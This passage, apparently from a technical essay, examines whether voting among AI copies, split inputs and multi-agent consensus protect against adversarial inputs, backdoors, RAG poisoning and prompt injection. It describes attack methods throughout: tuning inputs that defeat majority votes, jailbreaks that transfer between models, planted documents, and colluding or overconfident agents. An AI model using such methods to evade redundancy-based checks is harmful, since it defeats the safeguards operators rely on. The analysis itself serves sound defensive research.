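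When a task takes several steps, each copy may propose a first step based on its own plan. If the group adopts one copy's step and that copy later fails, the others lack the rest of its plan. The copies therefore need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

The copies must also have roughly equal abilities. In PBFT, a faulty replica can send false messages, but it cannot persuade a healthy one to break the protocol. Copies that deliberate can persuade one another, and a malicious participant much cleverer than the other two would probably dominate the discussion. Even if it could not get its own proposal adopted, it could swing the vote towards another participant's proposal that had a flaw the others had missed. Copies of one model are closer in ability than a mixture of weak and strong models would be.

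The last difference is that discussion takes time. A copy that has to criticise the others' proposals has less time to think about its own.

### Why reliability is not enough

One reader objected that the voting scheme relies on independent results, since combining three identical agents doesn't help. Another pointed out that if the agent is very likely to fail on a question, voting makes failure even more likely.

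Christiano replied that, by his definition, a "benign" policy (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation) must be benign for all inputs. Reliability amplification starts from an AI that behaves like a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and like a malicious one with probability ε. Failure then depends on which policy the system happens to draw, and separate draws can differ. If an input makes the policy fail every time, the AI does not meet the definition, and the problem belongs to security amplification.

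Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input, not by how rare such inputs are. Each round of amplification should multiply that difficulty. Developers would then train a new model to imitate the more secure system and repeat the process. His proposed method, meta-execution, divides the input so that no copy sees all of it.

The two kinds of amplification are complementary. Security amplification only has to make attacks unlikely to succeed, because voting can reduce the remaining probability further. But security amplification removes only vulnerabilities inherited from the humans whose judgement the AI learned to imitate. Christiano noted that the learning process introduces other vulnerabilities, which need a separate remedy.

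### The argument that copies do not help

The case against using identical copies as a defence has four premises:

1. The copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds.
2. They receive the same input.
3. An attacker can search for an input on which a copy fails.
4. On that input, the failing copies outvote the rest.

If all four hold, an attack that defeats one copy defeats the group, and adding copies doesn't make the attack harder. This is the all-or-none argument for deterministic replicas, which always give the same response to the same input. Language models' output, however, is usually partly random.

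### Random sampling

Suppose each copy fails on a given input x with probability p, and each makes its own random choices. The table shows how often a majority fails.

| One copy fails (p) | Majority of 3 fails | Majority of 11 fails | Majority of 101 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% | Almost never |
| 20% | 10% | 1.2% | Almost never |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
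| 80% | 90% | 99% | Almost always |

As with separately written programs, voting helps when p is below one half and hurts when it is above. The fourth premise is therefore false for weak attacks. An input that works 20% of the time against one copy would need about five attempts on average to succeed, but about 86 to fool a majority of 11 copies. The extra attempts make the system safer if the operator notices them, but help little if the attacker can try thousands of times unnoticed.

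If the attacker improves the input until it works on a single copy 60% of the time, adding copies to the voting group no longer protects it and instead makes the attack more reliable. The attacker can improve the input by testing versions of it on one copy, without interacting with the voting group.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes voting among calls to one model. According to the paper, such systems must assume that calls with different random seeds err independently, that each call errs less than half the time, and that the errors don't converge on one wrong answer. The first assumption is reasonable on a fixed input because each call makes its own random choices, but an attacker tries to break the second. For actions that break it, the paper recommends splitting up the action or using a more capable model, but the operator has to know which actions those are.

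An attacker can also break the third assumption by aiming for one particular output. Suppose 11 copies read an email containing a hidden instruction to pay $5,000 into a certain account. Four obey and issue the same payment order, while seven refuse in seven different wordings. If the system chooses the most common output, the payment goes through with only four votes. Requiring six identical outputs would block the payment, but it would also block most ordinary answers. Sorting the outputs into "pay" and "don't pay" before counting would solve this case, provided the attacker cannot also fool the sorting program.

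### Different prompts

An operator can weaken the second premise by giving each copy different instructions. Nitarach (2026) tested this in *Model Capability Dominates* on 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. One model attempted each problem eight times, and a vote weighted by confidence chose the answer. The model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs when every attempt had the same instructions. It solved 38 when the attempts were divided equally among four strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards. It solved 40 with each of two milder mixtures, which is well within the variation between runs with the same instructions.

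Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling had already made the errors uncorrelated. The correlation was negative in all 19 cases with both right and wrong attempts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the formula used always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, however the votes split. This matches the reported values of −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three. The scores still show that different instructions did not help much with this model.

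The experiment used ordinary problems, so it doesn't show what happens under attack. An input tuned to one set of instructions might fail under another, but an attacker who knows the instructions, or can guess their general form, can look for an input that works with all of them. Christiano also suggested asking about random variants of an input, which would stop attacks that depend on exact wording but not those whose underlying idea misleads the model.

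### Different models

Using different models removes the first premise, but the voters may still fail together. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of N voters, they are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. With ρ = 0.3, eight voters are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that above about 3.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate between models, especially between accurate ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

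How well using different models protects against an attacker depends on where the weakness comes from. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) contrasts backdoors with jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model during training, so an attacker would have to plant the same one in several separately developed models. Some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers, so an attacker can find such an input on one model and use it on the others.

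### Stopping when the models disagree

A system can also require more than a majority before it acts. If all 11 copies must approve an action, an input that works on each copy 60% of the time succeeds against the group only 0.4% of the time, compared with 75% under a majority vote. The attacker needs an input that works on each copy nearly every time. One that works 95% of the time would still succeed against the group 57% of the time. Unanimity also makes legitimate requests fail more often. If each copy wrongly rejects 1% of them, the group rejects about 10%. A single failing copy is also enough to stop the service, so unanimity suits rare and dangerous actions better than routine ones.

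Kalai and colleagues developed a method for outputs that rarely match word for word. It takes k models, of which at least s are supposed to be safe, and a number of rounds R:

1. Choose a model at random and have it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have generated that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all k.
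4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the unsafe one generates a harmful output that it gives a probability of 0.9. If each safe model gives that output a probability of 0.0001, the system accepts it about once in 3,000 times. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Nobody has to know which models are safe or define "unsafe" in advance.

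The guarantee does not require two-thirds of the models to be safe, because the models need not agree on a single answer and the system may decline to give one. The system is likely to answer only if a majority of the models are safe and assign similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, in which case the system hardly ever answers.

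Identical copies overlap completely, so the two averages in step 3 are always equal. The system therefore accepts the first output it generates and behaves exactly like a single copy. More generally, if every model gives an unsafe answer to some input, so does the system. The method protects against a minority of bad models, but an adversarial input can make all the copies misbehave at once.

### An attacker of limited skill

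The third premise, that an attacker can find a bad input, depends on the attacker's access to the model. An outsider may have only a few attempts before the operator notices, while someone with a copy of the weights can search for as long as they can pay for the computing.

Another AI may also search for adversarial inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, notes that many alignment proposals use helper models to train or check a main model. A main model trained to earn a helper's approval has an incentive to find inputs that fool the helper, and FAR AI expects helpers to be vulnerable. Replacing one helper with a panel of identical copies would not make such inputs much harder to find.

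Christiano told Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, that he would be happy with protection against attackers no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. A sufficiently powerful attacker could always break a system's physical security, but Christiano worried about ordinary security holes because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

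Dai did not see how this limit made defence any easier. The two ways he knew to secure a system were to prove it secure or to find its weaknesses before the attacker does. The limit is hard to define precisely enough for a proof. Testers can miss kinds of weakness that another AI within the same limit might find. They also rely on people to judge which failures are catastrophic, and people will miss some.

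Christiano answered that the only approach still in contention was adversarial training, perhaps combined with some way of amplifying its security. In adversarial training, developers search for bad inputs and train the model to handle them. Christiano acknowledged that his idea for amplification did not use the limit on the attacker.

Dai's doubt applies especially to identical copies. An attacker who can find an input that defeats one copy most of the time can also defeat a majority of any number of copies. Voting therefore helps against an attacker of limited skill only if they can find inputs that work occasionally but none that work more than half the time. Whether this is true has to be tested for each model, and the result may change when attackers get better tools.

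### Four AI modules and a vote

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running 3f + 1 AI modules in parallel and using a protocol such as PBFT to agree on one output. All the modules receive the same input, a leader proposes its output, and the system acts only if enough of the others endorse it.

They recommend using modules with different designs, training data, hardware and suppliers instead of identical copies, and warn that a flaw shared by more than f modules voids the guarantee. They acknowledge that modules with the same flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". The advice is sound, though modules from different suppliers can still fail together.

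The paper's claim that the protocol assures "agreement on a correct outcome" as long as most modules are correct is too strong. With seven modules, PBFT's guarantee fails if three are faulty, even though the other four are a majority. The paper's example of five modules with one possible fault allows an action after "at least 3 (or 4)" approvals, but the system needs four because two groups of three may share only the faulty module.

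A deeper problem is that PBFT calls a replica "correct" if it follows the protocol, even if its answers are unsafe. Each module has to judge the leader's proposed answer, and a bad input can corrupt that judgement. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that an AI assistant could compare three models' answers and treat one that differs from the others as faulty. If a jailbreak works on two of the three, the assistant would treat the third model's refusal as faulty.

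A majority vote can discard a correct warning. In deVadoss and Artzt's example of a self-driving car, four of five modules take an object on the road for a plastic bag, while the fifth takes it for a person and votes to brake, so the car drives on. They stipulate that the fifth module is mistaken, but the votes would be the same if there were a person in the road whom only that module could detect. Diversity among the modules makes this more likely, since radar is used alongside cameras because each can detect things the other misses.

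The two errors are also not equally bad. If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as stopping for a bag, the car should brake whenever the chance of a person is more than about one in 10,000. One alarm out of five could easily justify braking. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge elsewhere that a strict majority may miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. Yet they describe waiting for a quorum as the conservative choice, which is true only if doing nothing is safe, and a moving car that does nothing keeps driving towards the hazard.

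Letting any one module stop the car would protect the person, but a single faulty or deceived module could then stop it in fast traffic. Requiring two alarms prevents that, but the car would again ignore the only module that detects the person. A better design might have the car slow down after one alarm while it gathers more evidence, and brake hard after two.

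## Giving each AI copy only part of the input

Identical copies fail together when they all read the same bad input. If each copy reads a different part, an attacker who controls a few parts can affect only a few copies, and the rest can outvote them. This restores the assumption that at most f replicas fail, but f now depends on how much of the input the attacker controls. Each part is readable on its own, unlike the shares in secret sharing.

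### Ten documents and ten votes

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Normally one model reads all the documents together, so a single planted document can control the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called isolate-then-aggregate, in which separate copies of the model read separate documents and a program combines their answers.

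Suppose ten copies of an AI answer a multiple-choice question, each using a different one of ten documents. Before any tampering, seven copies choose A, two choose B and one chooses C. If an attacker replaces two documents, at worst two votes move from A to B, and A still wins by five to four. Each replaced document can narrow the lead by at most two votes, so replacing two cannot overturn a lead of more than four. A lead of exactly four could become a tie, since seven votes to three could become five to five.

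The same reasoning works in reverse for the operator, who sees only the votes after any attack. If the winner leads by more than four votes, ten honest documents would have produced the same winner. Xiang and colleagues know which documents are honest in their experiments, so they count only the votes from those eight. The lead among those votes has to exceed only two, because planted documents can add votes for a rival but cannot remove any.

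The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- At most two of the ten documents are planted. The search engine has to ensure this, because the vote cannot.
- Each copy's answer depends only on the question and its own document. The copies cannot confer, and the same document always produces the same answer.
- The question itself is harmless. Every copy reads it, so a jailbreak in the question reaches them all.
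- The program that counts the votes is ordinary code that the documents cannot influence.

One trusted program receives every vote, so the copies do not have to reach agreement among themselves. The system therefore needs only enough honest votes to win, not PBFT's 3f + 1 replicas. The winning answer may still be wrong if the honest documents are wrong.

Each model on a panel needs separate documents, even if the models are different. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a panel of three models that all read the same documents, and their votes became more unanimous as more of the text was poisoned. The paper concludes that independence comes from isolation rather than from using different vendors.

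### Combining answers in ordinary language

When a question isn't multiple choice, a program has to recognise "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. Xiang and colleagues extract the keywords from each copy's answer and keep those that appear in enough answers. Each answer counts only once towards any keyword, so a planted document can raise a keyword's count by at most one. A model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the documents.

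For longer texts, the program combines the copies' predictions one token at a time. Each copy gives every possible next token a probability, and the program adds up each token's probabilities across the copies. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, adding one planted document can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most 1. If the gap is small, the program can fall back on the token that the model would choose without any documents.

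These limits make it possible to certify an answer. For the keyword method, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of keywords that could remain after the count, whatever the attacker writes, and generate an answer from each set. They certify the question only if all of these answers are correct.

With one planted document among ten, they certified 69–71% of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy without an attack was 78–81%, so the guarantee covered most of the questions the system could answer. For short free-text answers, they certified only 26–38%. The system did much better against two known attacks, which succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 100% without the defence. It took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, despite reading ten times, because each reading was short.

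The certified figures are a better guide to what a determined attacker can do, because attacks improve. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks that plant a single document in a system with no defence. PoisonedRAG, one of the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues used, succeeded for 34%, 33% and 14% of the targets on three benchmarks, while a newer attack succeeded for 82%, 82% and 40%. The guarantee holds against any attack with one planted document, but it does not cover most free-text questions. If only one or two honest documents contain the answer, the copies that don't receive them have no useful information, and one planted document may be enough to determine the final answer.

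### Recovering the lost accuracy

Each copy has less information than a model that reads everything. Giving each copy several documents helps but leaves fewer votes. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, putting documents in groups of three eliminated a loss of seven percentage points in accuracy. However, ten documents then form only four groups, so two planted documents in different groups can control half the groups.

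*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose documents. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it uses the one the search engine ranked higher. A model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the answer. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. In the attacks, one of the ten carried a planted instruction. Figures for news questions are percentages of correct answers, and figures for biographies are quality scores out of 100.

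| Method | News: no attack | News: first document attacked | News: last document attacked | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: first document attacked | Biographies: last document attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| Keyword vote | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Largest consistent set | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The keyword vote loses 20 points on biographies even without an attack, because a list of common keywords leaves out much of what a biography needs. Choosing documents avoids almost all of that loss, but the final model then reads the original text, so a planted document that gets through can influence the whole answer. Shen and colleagues prove that this becomes very unlikely as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth are corrupt and the contradiction checker rarely errs. They argue that a planted document has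 to contradict the honest ones to change the answer. That seems reasonable for a false fact, but a document that looks harmless when read alone could pass the check and still affect the final model's answer.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares many small subsets of the documents and chooses one that is close in meaning to most of the others. More than half of the subsets must be free of planted text. If two of ten documents are planted, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain no planted text, but only 56 of the 120 groups of three do, so the condition holds for pairs and fails for triples. With a fifth of the documents poisoned, the method answered 71% of questions correctly on one benchmark and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. The proof limits how far planted documents can shift a numerical summary of the text's meaning, but does not guarantee that the final answer is right.

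Voting is less useful for choosing which documents to retrieve. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee covers a single winner, while a search returns several documents. A planted document that comes fifth in the vote can still reach the model.

### Splitting the training data

The same arithmetic can protect a model's training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one classifier on each group, and has the classifiers vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group based only on that example's contents, so inserting an example does not move any of the others. One inserted example therefore affects only one classifier's vote. Altering an existing example amounts to deleting it and inserting another, so it can change two votes.

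On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they certified at least half against only nine. A classifier needs more data to learn photographs than digits, so a designer cannot divide the training data among as many classifiers.

A later method, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several classifiers. There may be little room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

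*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the attacker can plant them only through the training data. It does not cover bad inputs in general, because all the classifiers read the same image when they are in use, and the vote is wrong if that image fools most of them.

### Limiting what each copy can report

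Another approach is to restrict what a copy can do after it has read something malicious. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a "map-reduce" pattern for this. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model processes. In the map step, a separate copy reads each document, with no access to tools that could do harm. The reduce step then combines the results in one of two ways:

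- Ordinary code combines them by a rule that a few false results cannot upset, such as a vote.
- A model with access to tools combines them, but only after a program has checked that each result has a harmless form, such as a number.

In their example, an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model did the whole job, an instruction hidden in a file could make it send other files to the attacker. In the map-reduce version, each copy reads one file and answers only yes or no. At most, a malicious file can be wrongly listed as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by sending a fake invoice. The model that writes the email must attach the files without reading them, because reading them would expose it to the hidden instruction.

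This pattern does not need an honest majority when each result concerns only its own file. Even if 900 of 1,000 files are malicious, the copies that read the other 100 classify them as they would if none were malicious. However, the copies can report very little, such as a yes or no, which is enough for sorting invoices but not for summarising a report.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026) allows somewhat richer results by turning the raw text into structured claims before any agent can act on it. A false claim can still get through if it has the right format.

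### Reading a sentence without seeing it

Voting across documents fails if the attacker wrote the whole input. Christiano's meta-execution is meant to handle this harder case by never showing any copy the whole input.

Copies exchange messages that contain text and pointers to other messages or copies. A copy that receives a question sees only the top-level message. It can follow a pointer, create another copy, ask a copy a question, or reply. Each of these steps uses part of a fixed budget, which a copy must share with any copies it consults.

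Christiano's example is an AI that fails whenever it sees, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can filter out the phrase. Meta-execution would handle a sentence that contains it as follows:

1. A copy receives a message that says, in effect, "the sentence with this list of words", with a pointer in place of the list.
2. Each word belongs to a separate copy, which has seen only that word and can answer questions about it.
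3. By asking such questions, other copies work out the structure of the sentence: it asserts that somebody lacks a certain property, and the property is that of currently performing a certain action.
4. Further copies reason about this structure without ever putting the words side by side.

The phrase might still turn up in a message that the copies write themselves. Christiano proposes having them vary their wording at random. The attacker then has to create a situation in which the copies are likely to write the exact phrase anyway, which should be much harder than typing it. Voting could reduce any small remaining risk. The method cannot protect an AI that fails on a common phrase such as "one more", because the copies would inevitably use it.

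Some bad inputs are harder to split up, such as a persuasive but wrong argument that some copy eventually has to judge. Christiano suggested that copies ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises while seeing only pointers to both. He thought an argument might still seem convincing however abstractly the copies examined it, and was not sure whether to count that as a weakness. A single small question can also be a bad input if it triggers a mistaken intuition that can't be broken down further.

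Christiano later noted that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution on its own clearly could not work. In a later post, *Universality and security amplification*, he gives meta-execution the more limited role of possibly answering a question without any copy considering anything as complex as the question itself. The plan would also require showing that the AI is safe on all sufficiently simple questions, and that a group behaves well whenever its members do. One reader doubted the second point, comparing the system to a bureaucracy that may behave badly even if everybody in it behaves well.

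### Inputs that cannot be split safely

Splitting an input can separate facts that are needed together. If one page of a contract sets a fee of $5,000 and another doubles all fees after March, a copy that reads only one page can't work out the fee for April. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one document can answer, and they suggest dividing harder questions into simple steps.

Dividing a task into steps gives an attacker a new opening, because the result of one step can determine what the system reads next. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined AI systems that search the web repeatedly and write reports in *Security of Deep Research Agents*. They note that the guarantees of isolate-then-aggregate cover only one round of searching. In 3,520 simulated runs, they planted pages that contained a made-up criterion for comparing the options but no instructions. The attacker's preferred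 option became the top recommendation in 16–28% of the reports.

The parts must also come from different sources. If one email is split into ten paragraphs and each goes to a different copy, the same person still wrote what all ten copies read. Similarly, a hundred replicas running on three computers count as only three for fault tolerance. Separate websites may not be independent either, since one attacker can publish on several.

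Finally, some requests are harmful only as a whole. If each copy sees only one harmless step of a dangerous plan, they will all vote to approve it. At least one copy therefore has to consider how the steps fit together, and an attacker can target that copy.

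## Experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents

In most of the voting schemes described so far, ordinary code counts the votes and announces the result. In several recent experiments, the models instead exchange messages and try to agree on an answer while some members of the group interfere. Each member is an agent, a language model that acts over several steps, such as reading the others' messages and replying.

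### Whether agents can agree at all

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents the simple task of agreeing on a number. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. A run ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it.

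Without faulty agents, a simple program could solve this task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. The agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller one, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every agent was honest.

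Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs, agents prompted to prevent agreement, to a group of eight honest agents. Even one saboteur made success rarer still. Most failed runs timed out, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number. PBFT also stalls rather than let healthy replicas contradict one another, but its guarantee holds whatever the f faulty replicas do. The saboteurs in this experiment all followed a single strategy and could not send different messages to different agents.

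The success condition is a form of strong validity, since the final number must be one that an honest agent proposed. By Neiger's bound, no protocol can guarantee this for a group of fewer than 52 agents when there are 51 possible numbers and one agent is faulty. The agents mostly failed to finish, so the bound does not explain their poor results.

Anand and Pappas (2026) found in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that a little ordinary code greatly helps agents reach agreement. They had 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model, try to agree on any number from 0 to 50, while malicious agents pushed towards both ends of the range to split the group. In one set of tests, the honest agents agreed in 70% of runs with no malicious agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. These are rough figures from ten runs each, but in theory 15 honest agents can always reach agreement despite seven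 malicious ones. With six malicious agents, the group failed in all 30 runs, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then had a program discard the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, much as a flight computer might discard extreme sensor readings. The success rate rose to about 100%. The program did not require an exact count of the malicious agents. When it allowed for six and there were four, two or none, the group still agreed every time. Without the program, the success rate was 60% even when no agents were malicious, so part of the benefit probably comes from showing the models a narrower spread of numbers.

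Both experiments used small models, and larger ones may do better. But conventional protocols already reach agreement reliably, so there is little reason to use a language model for that. Language models are more useful for producing and judging the proposals.

### Six "Byzantine" agents out of seven

When a question has a right answer, a group can do more than settle on a common value. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report success with six of seven agents faulty. They also ran tests with 14 of 15 faulty. Their method relies on confidence:

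1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score from 0 to 1.
2. An agent switches to a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher score than its own.
3. The group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

In one version, agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is right. With the classifier and every agent connected to every other, the share of agents holding the right answer rose from 14% (one in seven) to 100%, both on school mathematics and on a test of telling dangerous questions from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

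However, the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, not attackers. In one case, they ran GPT-3.5 Turbo while the good agents ran GPT-4o mini. Each test had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong. Even so, in the mathematics test where agents stated their confidence, 70% of the agents were right before they exchanged any messages. Only one of the seven agents was good, and it can account for at most 14 percentage points of that, so the six faulty agents must have been right about two-thirds of the time.

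Stated confidence was also much less useful on the safety questions. Accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% when all the agents were connected, and it fell from 20% to 9% when they were arranged in a tree.

Under this method, less confident agents copy more confident ones, so an agent that lies about its confidence can defeat it. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the method with four agents running a strong model, two running a weak one, and one adversary that repeated a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the agents' average accuracy fell from 62% to zero when all of them were connected.

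Lee and colleagues propose that agents ignore one another's claims and score every answer themselves. In each of six rounds, every agent discards up to three answers that it rates below its own, then reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. Most of the honest agents ended with the right answer on 77% to 83% of the problems from the same competition, depending on how the agents were connected.

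Another test, on the HMMT-25 competition, combined four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with three adversaries. The strong agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under Zheng and colleagues' method, but only to 93% under the new one. They would have done better still by ignoring all the other agents. The new method helped weaker models more. In a test on 500 problems with small open models, it raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the strong agents' from 68% to 72%. With seven agents, the method takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

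The protection depends on how well the agents score answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong, and that they tested only one kind of adversarial behaviour.

### Colluding judges

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), worker agents each write an answer, and separate evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, and picks the answer with the highest combined score.

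In Jo and Park's worked example, ten workers answered one exam question. Jo and Park simulated one malicious worker by inserting advertisements and changing numbers in its answer. Colluding evaluators gave that answer full marks and all the others zero. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when there were six colluders, but it chose the malicious answer when there were seven.

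Although the seven colluders were a minority of the 15 evaluators, they all gave identical scores while the honest evaluators differed among themselves, which can pull a geometric median towards the colluders. A simpler rule, adding up each evaluator's five scores and taking the ordinary median of the totals, might have prevented this. It would have given the best answer 66 out of 100 and the malicious one 39.

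The honest evaluators also made mistakes, ranking one wrong answer above two right ones. Across 100 exam questions, the system got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of quorum voting. That comparison is weak because Jo and Park assumed which answer each kind of vote would accept instead of running the votes.

A later survey, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), wrongly credits Jo and Park with a proof that Byzantine robustness for language-model agents requires new methods of verification. Their paper contains no theorems. Chu also argues that the classical guarantees do not apply because they assume deterministic agents, but the classical model allows faulty components to behave in any way, including randomly. State machine replication needs determinism only so that the healthy replicas' results match.

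### Why the one-third bound still holds

Three of these papers report success with more than a third of the agents faulty, and Anand and Pappas's trimming also kept working past that point. These results are consistent with the theorem that no protocol can guarantee agreement against everything a third of the participants might do.

One reason is that agents can check for themselves whether an answer is correct. A lieutenant in Lamport's story has to rely on reports of what the commander ordered, whereas an agent can solve a mathematics problem itself and use its work to judge the proposed answers. If it could do this perfectly, one correct answer would be enough, however many agents were faulty. This is the advantage of external validity, and it disappears when the agents cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

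Jo and Park also assume signatures, a synchronous network and an honest majority, and under those conditions the one-third limit does not apply anyway.

The other reason is that the simulated faults were far from the worst case, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Largest faulty share | What the faulty agents did | What a stronger attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | 4 of 12 | Disrupted the talks, with the same message to everyone | Tell different agents different things |
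| Anand and Pappas | More than a third | Proposed numbers near the ends of the range | Propose numbers among the honest ones |
| Zheng and colleagues | 14 of 15 | Tried to answer correctly with a weaker model | Claim full confidence in a wrong answer |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 of 7 | Repeated a weak model's answers with full confidence | Write answers designed to fool the scorers |
| Jo and Park | 7 of 15 evaluators | Gave full marks to an obviously bad answer | Promote an answer whose error is hard to see |

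Lee and colleagues successfully carried out the attack in the third row. A method that survives one simulated attack may therefore fail against another, whereas a proof covers every attack its assumptions allow.

### When the same fault reaches every agent

In all five experiments, only some agents were faulty. None tested sending the same malicious input to every agent, which defeats redundancy based on identical copies.

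*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes how groups of agents cope with faulty messages on 100 tasks, using three ways of connecting the agents and three choices of model. Switching to a flat arrangement fixed between 19% and 27% of the failed runs, while switching to a different model fixed at most 4.5%. The agents could recover if they had an unaffected route to the information they needed, but not if the same fault reached every route. However, these were communication faults, not messages designed to mislead a model.

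*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models have made AI judges more resistant to instructions hidden in malicious text. The committee's vote is correct if a majority of its models still give the right verdict despite such an instruction. But the paper also says that models with overlapping training data acquire common biases, so their errors are never fully independent. The value of a mixed group therefore depends on how often its members fail on the same inputs.

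### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. Leaving out the other questions keeps two models from looking similar just because both are usually right. By this measure, two models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture are more alike than other pairs.

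Choosing models from different families may not help much, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 estimates worth about 1.65 independent ones. Repeated estimates from one model scatter almost independently around that model's average, so averaging more of them removes the scatter. But the averages of different models tend to be wrong in the same direction, and more sampling does not correct that.

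In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared errors are especially bad for voting. Suppose six of 15 models are right. The right answer wins by six votes to three if the other nine split evenly among three wrong options, but loses by eight to six if eight of them choose the same one. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

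Adding members cannot fix this. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a proof that as a group grows, a majority vote's failure rate approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs have the same effect on separately written programs. An attacker targeting a mixed group needs to create only one such situation.

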